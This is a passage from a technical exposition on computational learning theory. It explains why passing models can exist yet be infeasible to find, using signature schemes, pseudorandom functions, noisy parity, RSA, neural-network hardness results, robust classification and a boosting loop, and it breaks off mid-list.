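Nobody knows how to derive this average-case hardness from the assumption that P differs from NP. Gutfreund and Ta-Shma (2006), in *New connections between derandomization, worst-case complexity and average-case complexity*, refer to a long line of research that tries to explain why such proofs have failed. They derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness, but only with an extra assumption and for a problem in a larger class than NP.

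The target also needs acceptable answers to the hard questions. One way to get both is to generate each question together with its answer. For example, anyone can choose two large primes, use their product as the question, and keep the primes as the answer. *Generating Hard, Certified Elements of NP-Complete Sets* (1989) calls a program that generates such pairs an "invulnerable generator" if an efficient adversary who sees only the question nearly always fails to find any acceptable answer.

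Such a generator can exist only if one-way functions exist. *On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness* (Livne, 2009) starts from this fact. To see why it holds, let f be the function that maps the generator's coin tosses to the question it produces. Someone who could invert f could take a question, find coin tosses that lead to it, and run the generator on them to get an acceptable answer. So if the answers are hard to find, f must be hard to invert.

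To separate whether a model exists from how hard it is to find, we need a target that anyone who knows a short secret can easily reproduce. The product of two primes doesn't give us one, because a model has to factor fresh products to pass, and nobody knows whether any small model can.

### A target that signs messages

A digital signature scheme provides such a target. It consists of three efficient procedures. The first generates a secret key and a matching public key, the second uses the secret key to sign a message, and the third uses the public key to check whether a signature is valid. Software companies sign updates this way so that a phone can check where an update came from before installing it.

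Suppose the target signs each message it receives with a secret key. The evaluator sends a random message and checks the signature with the public key, so it always accepts the target. A model that contains the secret key and the signing procedure behaves exactly like the target, so it passes with a distinction of zero. In Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, the secret key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so the passing model is a short standard program plus the key.

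The model learner receives some message-signature pairs and the evaluator's code, which includes the public key. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*, prove hardness results from the observation that a successful learner would be a forger. A forger in their sense has the public key and valid signatures on random messages, and tries to sign a message that is not among them. Given a model learner that succeeds at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, one could forge a signature as follows:

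1. Run the model learner on the message-signature pairs to obtain a model.
2. Draw a fresh random message.
3. Ask the model to sign it, and output the message with the model's answer.

The learner produces a passing model with probability at least 0.99, and a passing model signs the message correctly with probability at least 0.95, so the forgery succeeds at least 94% of the time. The chance that the fresh message was already among the pairs is negligible if messages are long. The forgery takes only as long as training the model and running it once, so if the scheme is secure, either the learner or the model must be slow.

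Relaxing the standard doesn't help the learner. A model whose signatures were valid only 1% of the time would break the scheme, so on typical keys efficient learners produce only models with a distinction close to 1. Letting the learner choose which messages the target signs doesn't help either, if the scheme is secure against forgers who can do the same, as cryptographers usually require. The evaluator has to choose the message it tests, because if it accepted any correctly signed message, a model could pass by replaying one of its samples.

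This hardness result rests on the unproven assumption that secure signature schemes exist, which is true if one-way functions exist. A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack on it needs about 2¹²⁸ operations, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, the search would take about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe, although someone could still discover a faster attack.

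The figure also assumes an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could break Ed25519 quickly, although cryptographers have designed other schemes to resist quantum attacks. The difficulty of some learning problems also depends on the type of computer. *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* (Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues, 2022) presents a class of distributions whose probabilities an efficient quantum procedure can learn to compute. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient classical procedure can.

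The evaluator learner has an easier task because it needs only the public key. If the target attaches this key to every signature, one sample is enough, and training the evaluator means copying the key into the checking program. The model learner can copy the same key, but the key only lets it check signatures.

A learner that has to produce an evaluator can sometimes build the test without being given a key. De and colleagues consider formulas made of conditions on three variables each, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". A learner sees random solutions of an unknown formula and has to produce new solutions that look equally random. Such formulas can express a signature check, so if known kinds of signature schemes are secure, no efficient learner can do this for all such formulas.

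Yet recovering the formula itself from the same samples is easy. For 100 variables there are 1,293,600 possible conditions on three different variables, and the learner crosses out every condition that some sample violates. The remaining conditions include all those of the true formula, so anything that satisfies them all is a real solution. With enough samples, nearly all of the true formula's solutions also satisfy them. The samples are therefore enough to build a reliable evaluator, but they are not enough to produce typical new solutions efficiently if the assumption about signatures holds.

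An evaluator can also rely on a secret. In *Learning to Impersonate*, Naor and Rothblum consider a setting where Alice and Bob share a secret and Eve watches Bob's messages in order to pass as him. Eve knows the procedures Bob runs but not the secret. With unlimited compute, she always succeeds after on the order of log|S|/(ε²δ²) rounds, where |S| is the number of possible secrets. For a 128-bit secret, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is a constant times 500 million rounds. In each round, she works out what Bob would send next under each remaining candidate secret. If nearly all the candidates lead to much the same message, she can imitate him. If they lead to different messages, she can expect his next message to narrow down the secret. An Eve limited to efficient computation can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

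### Computing probabilities and producing samples

The signature evaluator reveals whether an answer is valid. Even a more informative evaluator, which gives the exact probability of each outcome under the target, may not help the learner produce outcomes. Naor (1996), in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, shows this for the class of distributions introduced earlier. A learner can efficiently obtain a program that computes the probabilities, but it cannot feasibly obtain one that samples from the distribution, even approximately, unless it can invert the underlying cryptographic function.

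A signature scheme in which every message has exactly one valid signature shows how this is possible. If messages are k bits long and the target signs a random one, each valid pair of message and signature has probability 2⁻ᵏ and every other pair has probability zero. Anyone with the public key can check whether a pair is valid, and so knows the whole distribution in the sense that they can compute any probability in it, but they would still have to forge a signature to produce a valid pair for a new message.

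Naor also shows that for some distributions, the model must grow quickly as its accuracy improves. Tewari states that its size must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error, so reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 requires a model about ten times as large. In the standard theory of learning to predict labels, the model's description need only grow with the logarithm of 1/ε. Naor's construction relies on pseudorandom generators, so it does not show whether natural distributions behave this way.

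In the reverse situation, samples are easy to generate but their probabilities are hard to compute. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) studies strings of n bits that a simple circuit makes from hidden coin flips. Each output bit depends on at most k of the coin flips, and is 0 only if all of those flips are 0. Output bits can share coin flips, so they can be correlated in complicated ways.

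For small k, a learner can reconstruct this circuit by counting zeros. An output that depends on three coin flips is 0 in about 1/8 of the samples. If two such outputs are both 0 in about 1/32 of the samples, together they depend on five different coin flips, so they must share one. Kearns and colleagues give an efficient procedure that uses counts like these to recover, with high probability, a circuit with exactly the right distribution. The circuit can then generate any number of new samples.

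When k is at least 3, researchers believe, without proof, that no efficient procedure can compute the probability of a given output in general, even for someone who has the circuit. One can encode a formula in an output string so that the string's probability determines how many solutions the formula has, and counting these solutions is at least as hard as any problem in NP. For example, take three variables a, b and c and the conditions "a or b" and "b or c". Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both, and the corresponding string has probability 5/64.

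Neither ability implies the other, and the same is true of learning to produce samples and learning to label them. Xiao proves that if an efficient procedure could learn to produce samples from every distribution that a circuit of at most n² gates generates, another efficient procedure could learn to label data as well as any circuit of that size, provided the data come from an efficient process. But Xiao also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are narrower classes for which learning to produce samples is easy and learning to label them is hard.

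### The cost of blind search

The simplest way to use the evaluator's code is to draw candidate models at random and test each one. If a random candidate passes with probability p, the search takes 1/p trials on average. The chance that t trials all fail is (1 − p)ᵗ, which is at most e^(−pt), so about 4.6/p trials give a 99% chance of success. For p = 1/1000, the average is 1,000 trials, and a 99% chance of success takes about 4,600.

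Each trial takes a few hundred questions if it must distinguish a model that gives acceptable answers 95% of the time from one that does so 90% of the time. The number rises slowly as p falls, because the search tests more bad candidates and any of them could pass by chance.

The value of p depends on both the evaluator and how the learner draws its candidates. If the learner can use samples of the target to narrow the candidates so that one in 2²⁰ passes instead of one in 2⁴⁰, the search becomes about a million times shorter.

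A learner with the evaluator's code needs at most as much computation as blind search, and may need far less. Guessing secret keys for Ed25519 at random would take more than 2²⁵⁰ trials on average. The best known classical attack exploits the algebra of the scheme and needs about 2¹²⁸ operations, which is far fewer but still infeasible. A learner that sees only verdicts has no code to examine for such structure.

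### Evaluators that are cheap to satisfy

A known evaluator can take much less computation to pass if its list of questions is fixed. Suppose the list has 1,000 questions, one random answer in 10¹² is acceptable, and the learner can test a billion answers a second. Finding one acceptable answer takes about 17 minutes on average, so the learner can complete the list in about 12 days and store the results in a table. A model that uses this table answers instantly and passes, but fails on any question outside the list. If the evaluator drew fresh questions instead, a model that relied on the same search would need about 17 minutes for every answer. Some searches remain infeasible even with a fixed list, such as forging signatures for 1,000 known messages when the samples don't happen to include those signatures.

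Passing also takes little computation if many answers are acceptable. When one random answer in 20 is acceptable, a model that contains V can guess until V accepts. With up to 59 guesses per question, it finds an acceptable answer more than 95% of the time, so it passes at ε = 0.05 without having learned anything about the target.

But an acceptable answer may not be typical, and an evaluator may check whether it is. If every condition in a formula requires at least one of two variables to be true, setting all the variables to true satisfies the formula. However, De and colleagues prove, again assuming secure signatures, that no efficient learner can use random solutions of an unknown formula of this kind to produce new solutions that are equally random.

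A score that rises gradually as the model improves can shorten the search even when acceptable answers are extremely rare. A lock with 20 digits has 10²⁰ combinations, and someone who learns only whether it has opened must try half of them on average. If the lock also shows how many digits are correct, they can change one digit at a time and keep each change that raises the count, which takes at most nine changes per digit, or 180 in all. When a known evaluator's score varies smoothly with a model's internal numbers, a searcher can use calculus to work out how to adjust all of them at once, although the search may stop at a model that no small change improves. Signature checks provide no such guidance, because they reject a signature with one wrong bit just as they reject a random string.

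Evaluators with very similar tests can differ greatly in how hard they are to pass. Suppose a test gives every bit of an answer a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and accepts if the total reaches a threshold. Setting every bit with a positive weight to 1 and the rest to 0 passes this test if any answer does. De and colleagues give an efficient procedure that learns, from random accepted answers alone, to generate new ones with nearly the right distribution. If the test requires two weighted sums to reach their thresholds, no efficient procedure can learn to generate accepted answers this way for all choices of weights, assuming secure digital signatures exist. Even finding a single accepted answer is then NP-complete, because two sums can be used to force a total to equal an exact number.

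Many tests with two sums are still easy, for instance when all the weights are positive and setting every bit to 1 satisfies both. The hard cases in the proof are those whose weights encode a signature check. Showing that a passing model is hard to find therefore requires an argument about the particular evaluator and target. The speed of the test and the NP-completeness of the general problem are not enough.

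## Learning a passing model from examples

The evaluator in the signature example used a public key to recognise valid answers, whereas an evaluator with an ordinary held-out test set only compares the model's answers with stored ones that the learner hasn't seen. Finding a model that passes this test can still be infeasible, even if every answer is a single yes or no and a small perfect model exists.

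### Predicting a pseudorandom function

Suppose the target is a pseudorandom function that has a 128-bit key and answers yes or no to any 128-bit question. The model learner has the function's standard program but not the key, and it receives some random questions with their answers. A model that runs this program with the right key gives exactly the target's answers, so its distinction is zero.

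A learner with unlimited compute needs only 1,820 random examples to pass at ε = 0.05 with probability above 99%. It can try every key and keep one that fits all the examples. A key is bad if its function disagrees with the target on more than 5% of questions. A bad key fits m random examples with probability at most 0.95ᵐ, and there are at most 2¹²⁸ bad keys, so with 1,820 examples the chance that any bad key fits them all is below 1%.

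If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, traces the argument to the 1984 paper in which Leslie Valiant founded the field. Suppose that, for a random key, an efficient learner had a 99% chance of producing a model that answers at least 60% of new questions correctly. Someone who can request the values of an unknown function could then find out whether it is pseudorandom or truly random:

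1. Request the function's values on random questions and give these examples to the learner.
2. Put 1,000 new random questions to the model that the learner produces.
3. Request the function's values on the same 1,000 questions and count the model's correct answers.
4. Declare the function pseudorandom if the count is above 550, and random otherwise.

If the function is truly random, its value on a new question is a coin flip independent of the examples, so any model has a 1/2 chance of being right on each question. By Hoeffding's inequality, it then gets more than 550 right less than 0.7% of the time. If the function is pseudorandom, the model gets more than 550 right at least 98% of the time. The procedure takes little longer than running the learner, so it would efficiently distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which is impossible by the definition of a pseudorandom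 function.

A smaller advantage would also distinguish the function from a random one. Detecting an accuracy of 1/2 + γ takes on the order of 1/γ² test questions, which is still efficient unless γ is negligible. So the held-out test always accepts the target, but accepts an efficient learner's model only about half the time. Choosing the training questions doesn't help the learner, because a pseudorandom function must look random even to observers who choose their questions.

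Some unproven assumption is unavoidable here. Servedio points out that if P equalled NP, an efficient procedure could find a small circuit that fits the examples whenever one exists, and with enough examples such a circuit would also be accurate on new questions.

Extra data may not help either, if the learner could have produced the data itself. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed this with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. One version of the RSA cryptosystem encrypts a number x by computing x³ and keeping the remainder after division by N, a public number that is the product of two secret primes. With N = 5 × 11 = 55, the number 2 becomes 8. To decrypt the result, the holder of the secret raises it to a secret power, here 27, and again takes the remainder. Dividing 8²⁷ by 55 leaves a remainder of 2, the original number.

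Suppose the target decrypts. The learner can make as many examples as it likes by choosing x, encrypting it, and writing down the pair in reverse order. If it could learn to decrypt new messages from such examples, anyone could break the code. No efficient learner can do so if recovering x from its encrypted form is infeasible when the primes are large, which researchers believe but have not proved. (A large quantum computer could do it efficiently.)

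Kearns and Valiant also found that the function to be learned can be quite simple. Most of the work in decryption is repeatedly squaring the encrypted number, which requires no secret. If each question already contains these squares, the function only needs to multiply some of them, and a Boolean formula of polynomial size can do that. So under the same kind of assumption, no efficient procedure can learn all such formulas.

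Servedio recounts that in 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived similar hardness results for several simple classes from a new assumption about random logical constraints. An efficient algorithm soon refuted the assumption, but later papers derived some of the results from other assumptions, which have not been refuted so far.

### Parity with noise

Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to be unpredictable, but a rule that nobody designed for secrecy also seems hard to learn. Suppose each question is a string of 100 random bits, and the target's answer depends only on the bits in 5 fixed positions, which the learner doesn't know. The answer is 1 if an odd number of these bits are ones and 0 otherwise, but each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped.

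A passing model only has to contain the five positions and the error rate. It needs the errors because a model that always gives the correct parity fails at ε = 0.05. The held-out test accepts that model with probability 0.9 and the target with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the model's distinction is 0.08. If the model adds 10% errors of its own, its distinction is zero. A model that flips a fair coin has a distinction of 0.32.

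There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 positions out of 100. The right set predicts 90% of the labels on average, and every other set predicts 50%. The learner can therefore look for a set that predicts more than 70% of the labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a particular set falls on the wrong side of this threshold after m examples is at most e^(−0.08m). With 285 examples, these probabilities add up to less than 1% over all the sets.

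More hidden positions require only a few more examples, but far more computation:

| Hidden positions | Sets to try | Examples needed | Time at a billion label checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75,287,520 | about 285 | 21 seconds |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | about 440 | 88 days |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | about 655 | 11 million years |

The learner can't approach the right set gradually. A set with four correct positions and one wrong one still predicts only half the labels correctly, because its parity is wrong whenever the bit it misses differs from the bit it wrongly includes.

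Without the errors, the problem would be easy. Each example gives an equation for whether the hidden bits add up to an odd or even number, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to cancel unknowns, solves 100 such equations in about a million steps. But adding equations also combines their errors. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum et al., 2003) shows that the sum of s equations has the correct label with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)ˢ/2, where η is the error rate. With 10% errors, a sum of 10 equations is right 55% of the time and a sum of 50 is right 50.0007% of the time. Elimination typically combines dozens of equations, so its answer is little better than a guess.

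The learner can instead keep drawing batches of 100 examples until it gets one without errors, which happens about once in 37,600 batches. It solves each batch and checks the solution on a few hundred other examples. Only about 29% of error-free batches determine a unique solution, so the learner needs about 130,000 batches on average. An ordinary computer can solve that many in minutes, even with 20 hidden positions. The difficulty is how fast the work grows with the number of bits. With 1,000 bits and the same error rate, only about one in 6 × 10⁴⁵ batches of 1,000 examples has no errors.

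Blum and colleagues found a faster method for longer strings. With an enormous supply of examples, the learner can find pairs that agree on a whole block of positions, and adding the two examples in a pair cancels that block. Isolating an unknown then takes far fewer additions, so enough of the signal survives. For n bits and a constant error rate, the method takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time and about as many examples. Servedio describes this as still the best known method for the general problem.

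When only k positions matter, some methods are faster than trying every set of k. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal, 2015) cites a 2011 algorithm whose running time depends mainly on the number of ways to choose k/2 positions instead of k. For 10 hidden positions out of 100 and 10% errors, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁸ steps, ignoring a term that vanishes as the total number of positions grows, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates for trying every set.

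*Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024) gives a method for low error rates. It chooses a random subset of k/η positions, where k is the number of positions that matter and η is the error rate, assumes that the subset contains all k, and applies elimination to this smaller problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 positions matter and 1% of the labels are wrong. A random subset of 1,000 positions contains all 10 with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and 1,000 examples are free of errors with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The method therefore takes a few hundred trillion rounds of elimination, whereas an exhaustive search would have 2.7 × 10³³ sets of 10 positions to try.

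In all these methods for a constant error rate, the exponent in the running time still grows in proportion to k. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm does better when k is small compared with n. For any fixed k, such as 5, the running time is polynomial, so the problem is only hard if k grows with n. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) shows how to turn a procedure that roughly estimates the number of hidden positions into one that finds them.

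The hardness of learning noisy parities is an unproven conjecture, and a stronger one than the existence of one-way functions. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes the conjecture as widely believed even when the error rate is as low as 1/√n, which is 1% for strings of 10,000 bits.

### Learning to generate examples

In the held-out test, the evaluator chooses the question. The task changes if the model has to generate both the question and the answer. Kearns and colleagues compared learning a generator of new samples with learning a probability program, which computes the probability of a given sample. (The probability program is what they call an "evaluator".)

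Pseudorandom functions make both tasks infeasible, if one-way functions exist. Suppose each sample is a random question followed by the function's one-bit answer. A generator learned from these samples can produce a new question and answer, which can then be checked against the function's actual value. If the function is pseudorandom and the generator is accurate, the two will nearly always match. If the function is truly random, they will match half the time, because the learner had no information about its value on the new question. An efficient learner would therefore make it possible to distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one efficiently, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness.

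This test requires the function's value on a question that the generator picked. To test a probability program, the tester can use random questions. The tester takes a random example, compares the probabilities the program assigns to the question paired with each of the two answers, and predicts the likelier answer. Pirnay and colleagues use this difference to show that probability programs are hard to learn under the weaker assumption that some functions look random to observers who see their values only on random questions. They leave open whether the same assumption makes generators hard to learn.

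A learner can find it easy to generate questions together with their answers even when predicting the answer to a given question is infeasible. Suppose each sample is an RSA-encrypted message followed by its decryption. A learner that knows the modulus N can choose a random number, encrypt it, and output the encrypted version followed by the original. These pairs have exactly the target's distribution, so they pass every evaluator that only looks at pairs, however powerful. But the learner can't decrypt a message that someone else chooses, so an evaluator that picks the encrypted message can detect a failure that the model's own samples don't reveal.

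Learning can also be hard when the data have no labels. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) studies distributions over n-bit strings in which the probability of a string depends on only k of its bits. Keeping only the strings labelled 1 and discarding the labels turns the noisy-parity problem into a problem of this kind. In the example with 10% errors, 90% of the remaining strings have an odd number of ones in the hidden positions. A procedure that learned such distributions could find these positions, with extra work that grows exponentially in k but only polynomially in the other quantities. So if noisy parities are hard to learn, these distributions are too.

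Xiao's theorem states that learning to generate is at least as hard as learning to classify. It concerns a learner that can imitate every distribution produced by circuits up to a certain size, so the RSA example doesn't contradict it. The proof first uses this learner to build, from labelled examples, a circuit C that turns coin flips into new labelled examples. By the argument of Kearns and colleagues, the same learner could also tell pseudorandom functions from random ones, which gives an efficient way to run circuits backwards. To label a new question x, one runs C backwards to find coin flips that produce x, then reads off the label C attaches to x.

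Xiao defends the restriction to questions that an efficient process generates by citing a widely held thesis that physical processes are themselves efficient computations. He also shows that the usual kinds of proof in complexity theory can't remove the restriction. The two tasks also differ in that boosting can combine many classifiers that are barely better than guessing into an accurate one, but no such procedure is known for generators.

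### Hard learning problems and one-way functions

If one-way functions exist, some targets are infeasible to learn. Impersonation can be infeasible to learn only if they exist, because without them Naor and Rothblum's Eve can efficiently learn to imitate every efficient Bob.

Unlike the targets above, Bob may change his behaviour over time. He might send the same message for a million rounds and only then start using his secret, so Eve can't fix in advance how long she will watch. She has to use her knowledge of his procedures to decide when she has seen enough.

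Even with unlimited compute, Eve needs on the order of 1/δ + log|S|/ε rounds to imitate some Bobs, where |S| is the number of possible secrets. For a 128-bit secret, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is a constant times 2,660. The upper bound for the same values was a constant times 500 million, though Naor and Rothblum suspect that their analysis of it is loose. In ordinary learning from examples, a learner can cut its chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% by repeating its work a few times. Because of the 1/δ term, Eve has to watch some Bobs on the order of 100 times longer to get the same reduction.

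In *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption*, Liu, Mazor and Pass link one learning problem to two kinds of cryptography. A sampler produces labeled questions, and a small circuit exists that labels nearly all of them correctly. The learner must find a circuit that labels at least two-thirds of new questions correctly. The paper considers both a learner that receives only samples and one that can also read the sampler's code.

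Liu and colleagues restrict the problem to samplers that are "computationally shallow". A string is shallow if the shortest program that prints it within a time limit is at most a few bits longer than the shortest program that prints it with no limit. The restriction applies to the sampler's code and the accurate circuit's code taken together. Strings with a large difference between the two lengths are rare and, under a further assumption, take a long time to find, so they regard shallow instances as the natural ones.

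For a learner that only receives samples, the problem is hard if and only if one-way functions exist. For a learner that also has the sampler's code, it is hard if and only if public-key encryption exists. "Hard" here means that every efficient learner fails on some shallow instance, a weaker requirement than failing on typical ones.

The connection with encryption comes from a protocol in which Alice and Bob agree on a secret bit string over a public line. Alice generates a sampler and a circuit that labels its questions, checks that the two agree, and sends Bob only the sampler. Bob runs the sampler to get a question and its label, then sends back only the question. Alice labels the question with her circuit, so both now have the label. An eavesdropper sees the sampler's code and the question. If she could work out the label, she could also solve the learning problem.

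No one knows whether the two versions are equally hard. This amounts to whether public-key encryption follows from one-way functions. If one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't, efficient learners cannot learn some shallow targets from samples alone, but could learn them if they knew how the samples were made.

### Small neural networks

Cryptographic functions and parities may seem unlike what people train models to do, so researchers have asked whether data produced by a small neural network are easier to learn. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A generative network turns random numbers drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution into a sample of d numbers. The learner is given only these samples and must generate new ones with nearly the same distribution as the originals.

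*Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer in which each output combines at most about log d ReLUs. It proves that no polynomial-time learner based on statistical queries (requests for approximate averages over the data) can learn all such networks. A learner with unlimited compute needs only polynomially many samples, because relatively few numbers specify the network.

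The hard distributions look Gaussian in every direction except a secret one. Along that direction they are far from Gaussian, but their average values of x, x², x³ and so on match a Gaussian's up to some power m. For example, a variable that takes only the values −√3, 0 and √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, has the same averages as a standard Gaussian up to the fifth power. To detect the difference, a learner has to know roughly which direction to test, and there are a great many directions in d dimensions. The proof shows that the learner needs at least d^(m+1) statistical queries once d is large enough. With m = 5 and d = 1,000, this would be 10¹⁸ queries. As d grows, the networks can match more averages, so the number of queries eventually exceeds every polynomial in d.

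The result requires no cryptographic assumption, but it applies only to statistical-query learners. These include most popular training methods but not Gaussian elimination, which learns noiseless parities even though no efficient statistical-query learner can. So another kind of efficient learner could still exist for these networks.

Most later hardness results concern predicting a network's output from its input, which is a different task because the learner sees both:

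- *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) proves that ReLU networks of depth three remain hard to learn on Gaussian inputs even after small random changes to their weights, so the difficulty isn't confined to a few contrived settings of the weights. The proof assumes that a particularly simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists. With one layer fewer, an efficient algorithm was already known for such randomly altered networks.
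- *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that even a single ReLU is hard to learn agnostically, meaning that the learner has to predict nearly as well as the best ReLU when the data don't follow any ReLU exactly.
- *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends hardness to networks with one hidden layer of polynomial size, Gaussian inputs and a small amount of Gaussian noise. It rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers every efficient learner, not only those that use statistical queries.

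Further restrictions can make the problem easy again. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) gives an efficient method for learning networks that add up ReLUs with only positive weights.

*Barron Optimal Transport I* (2026) lists as an open question which simple generative networks an efficient algorithm can learn to imitate. It notes that the learner sees only a network's outputs, not the random inputs that produced them, which makes it easier to hide information by matching averages.

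### Robust classifiers

A small change to the evaluator can turn an easy learning task into an infeasible one. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone alters a few pixels. A robust classifier must give the right label for every input close to the original. An evaluator that tests for robustness draws a labelled example, alters it slightly, and accepts if the model still gives the right label.

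*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) constructs such a task, assuming that one-way functions exist. The first bit of each input is the label. The remaining bits encode a random string x and a copy of the label that is flipped whenever a pseudorandom function equals 1 on x. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so one can recover both x and the copy even after some of these bits have changed.

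For unaltered inputs, a classifier can read the label from the first bit. If the evaluator overwrites that bit, the classifier has to unscramble the label, which requires predicting the pseudorandom function on a new string. A small program that contains the key can do this even if an adversary changes an eighth of all the bits, but without the key, no efficient learner can produce a classifier that does noticeably better than guessing on the altered inputs.

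Degwekar and colleagues use a second task to show that learning a robust classifier can be hard even when the data are easy to imitate. An efficient learner can generate new labelled examples and classify unaltered ones, but under a version of the noisy-parity assumption it can't learn to classify altered ones, even though an efficient robust classifier exists. They also construct tasks for which no efficient robust classifier exists.

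They doubt that natural tasks behave like this. They prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn, one can build a one-way function from it, and they would find it very surprising if classifying images gave rise to cryptography. They suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn it probably exists but nobody has found it yet. Their proof only covers tasks in which a single efficient method of altering inputs defeats every efficient learner. If each learner fails against a different method, a robust classifier could be infeasible to learn without the task yielding a one-way function.

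## Building a passing model by repeatedly finding differences

The infeasible cases so far each involve a particular kind of target, but a general procedure can build a passing model for any target, given a way to find the remaining differences between the model and the target. The procedure applies to evaluators that see one random question with a yes-or-no answer, the setting in which the regularity lemma guarantees that a small passing model exists.

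### The boosting loop

The target's answer y is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The model's average answer to a question x is p(x), a number between −1 and 1, so it answers yes with probability (1 + p(x))/2. As before, an evaluator's test is the difference between its verdicts (1 or 0) on the two answers, c(x) = e(x, +1) − e(x, −1). The evaluator's distinction is then half the absolute value of the average of c(x)·(y − p(x)) over the target's data.

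The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with p(x) = 0 for every question, which is a model that flips a fair coin.
2. Search the class for a test c, or the negative of one, for which the average of c(x)·(y − p(x)) is more than ε.
3. If there is none, stop. Every evaluator in the class now has a distinction of at most ε/2.
4. Otherwise, replace p with p + εc, clip the result so that it lies between −1 and 1, and go back to step 2.

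Computer scientists call this kind of procedure boosting, because it combines many weak tests into one strong model.

The loop must stop because each round lowers the average squared error, (y − p)². Adding εc to the model changes the squared error to

(y − p − εc)² = (y − p)² − 2εc(y − p) + ε²c².

The average of c(y − p) is more than ε, so the middle term lowers the squared error by more than 2ε². The last term raises it by at most ε², because c lies between −1 and 1. The error therefore falls by more than ε² in each round. Clipping cannot raise the error, because y is −1 or 1 and clipping only moves p(x) closer to both. The error starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the loop ends within 1/ε² rounds. For ε = 0.1, the loop produces a model that passes at level 0.05 in at most 100 rounds.

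The earlier target answers yes to 80% of the questions that begin with a 1 and to 30% of those that begin with a 0, so its average answers are 0.6 and −0.4. Suppose the class contains a test that equals 1 on questions that begin with a 1 and 0 elsewhere, and a matching test for questions that begin with a 0. With ε = 0.1, the loop adds the first test four times and subtracts the second twice, then stops. The resulting model says yes 70% of the time after a 1 and 40% of the time after a 0. It is still off by ten percentage points in each group, but each group contains only half of the questions, so the distinction is exactly 0.05.

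Step 2 takes nearly all the computation. If the class is a list of a million tests, the learner can estimate a million averages in each round, or 100 million in all, which an ordinary computer can do. If the class is all 2¹⁰⁰ evaluators that can be written in 100 bits, there are too many to try one by one, and the learner needs a faster way to search.

The search is a learning problem. Each example (x, y) can be given a random label z that is +1 or −1 and has average (y − p(x))/2. If a test takes only the values +1 and −1, and its average product with the model's error is more than 0.1, it predicts z correctly more than 52.5% of the time. So step 2 must find a predictor of z slightly better than guessing whenever the class contains one, which is a weak form of agnostic learning. It has to be agnostic because z depends on the model's current mistakes as well as the target's answers, so it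 may follow no rule in the class even if the target does. If the class consists of parities and the target is a noisy parity, the first search is already the noisy-parity problem.

### Imitating without learning

A better procedure might find a passing model without this search, since a model can pass without containing any useful information about the target. Suppose each question consists of three random bits and the target's answer is the third bit. Each evaluator receives the answer and the number of ones in the question, but not their positions. A model that copies the first bit passes all these evaluators with a distinction of zero, because the number of ones gives exactly as much information about the first bit as about the third.

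Yet this model is right only half the time. A rule that outputs the majority of the three bits also depends only on the number of ones, and it is right 75% of the time. Processing the model's answers cannot raise their accuracy to 75%, because the first bit is independent of the third. So finding one passing model can be much easier than learning to predict as well as the best rule in the class.

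*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this example with n bits and symmetric evaluators, which are unaffected by reordering the bits. Earlier work had shown that a passing model does predict as well as the best rule if it is also calibrated. For example, when a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of yes, the answer is yes 70% of the time. The model that copies the first bit is badly calibrated because it is always certain and often wrong. Even after recalibration, it predicts no better than a coin flip.

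Casacuberta and colleagues prove that a procedure for finding passing models is nevertheless enough for agnostic learning, provided the learner can call it many times and choose each request in the light of earlier results. Both directions hold for any class of tests and any fixed distribution of questions:

- **From learning to passing.** With O(1/ε²) calls to an agnostic learner whose accuracy is on the order of ε, one can build a model for which no test in the class has an average product with the error above ε. This is the boosting loop. The regularity lemma of 2009 supplied the form of the model, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 that an agnostic learner can find the tests.
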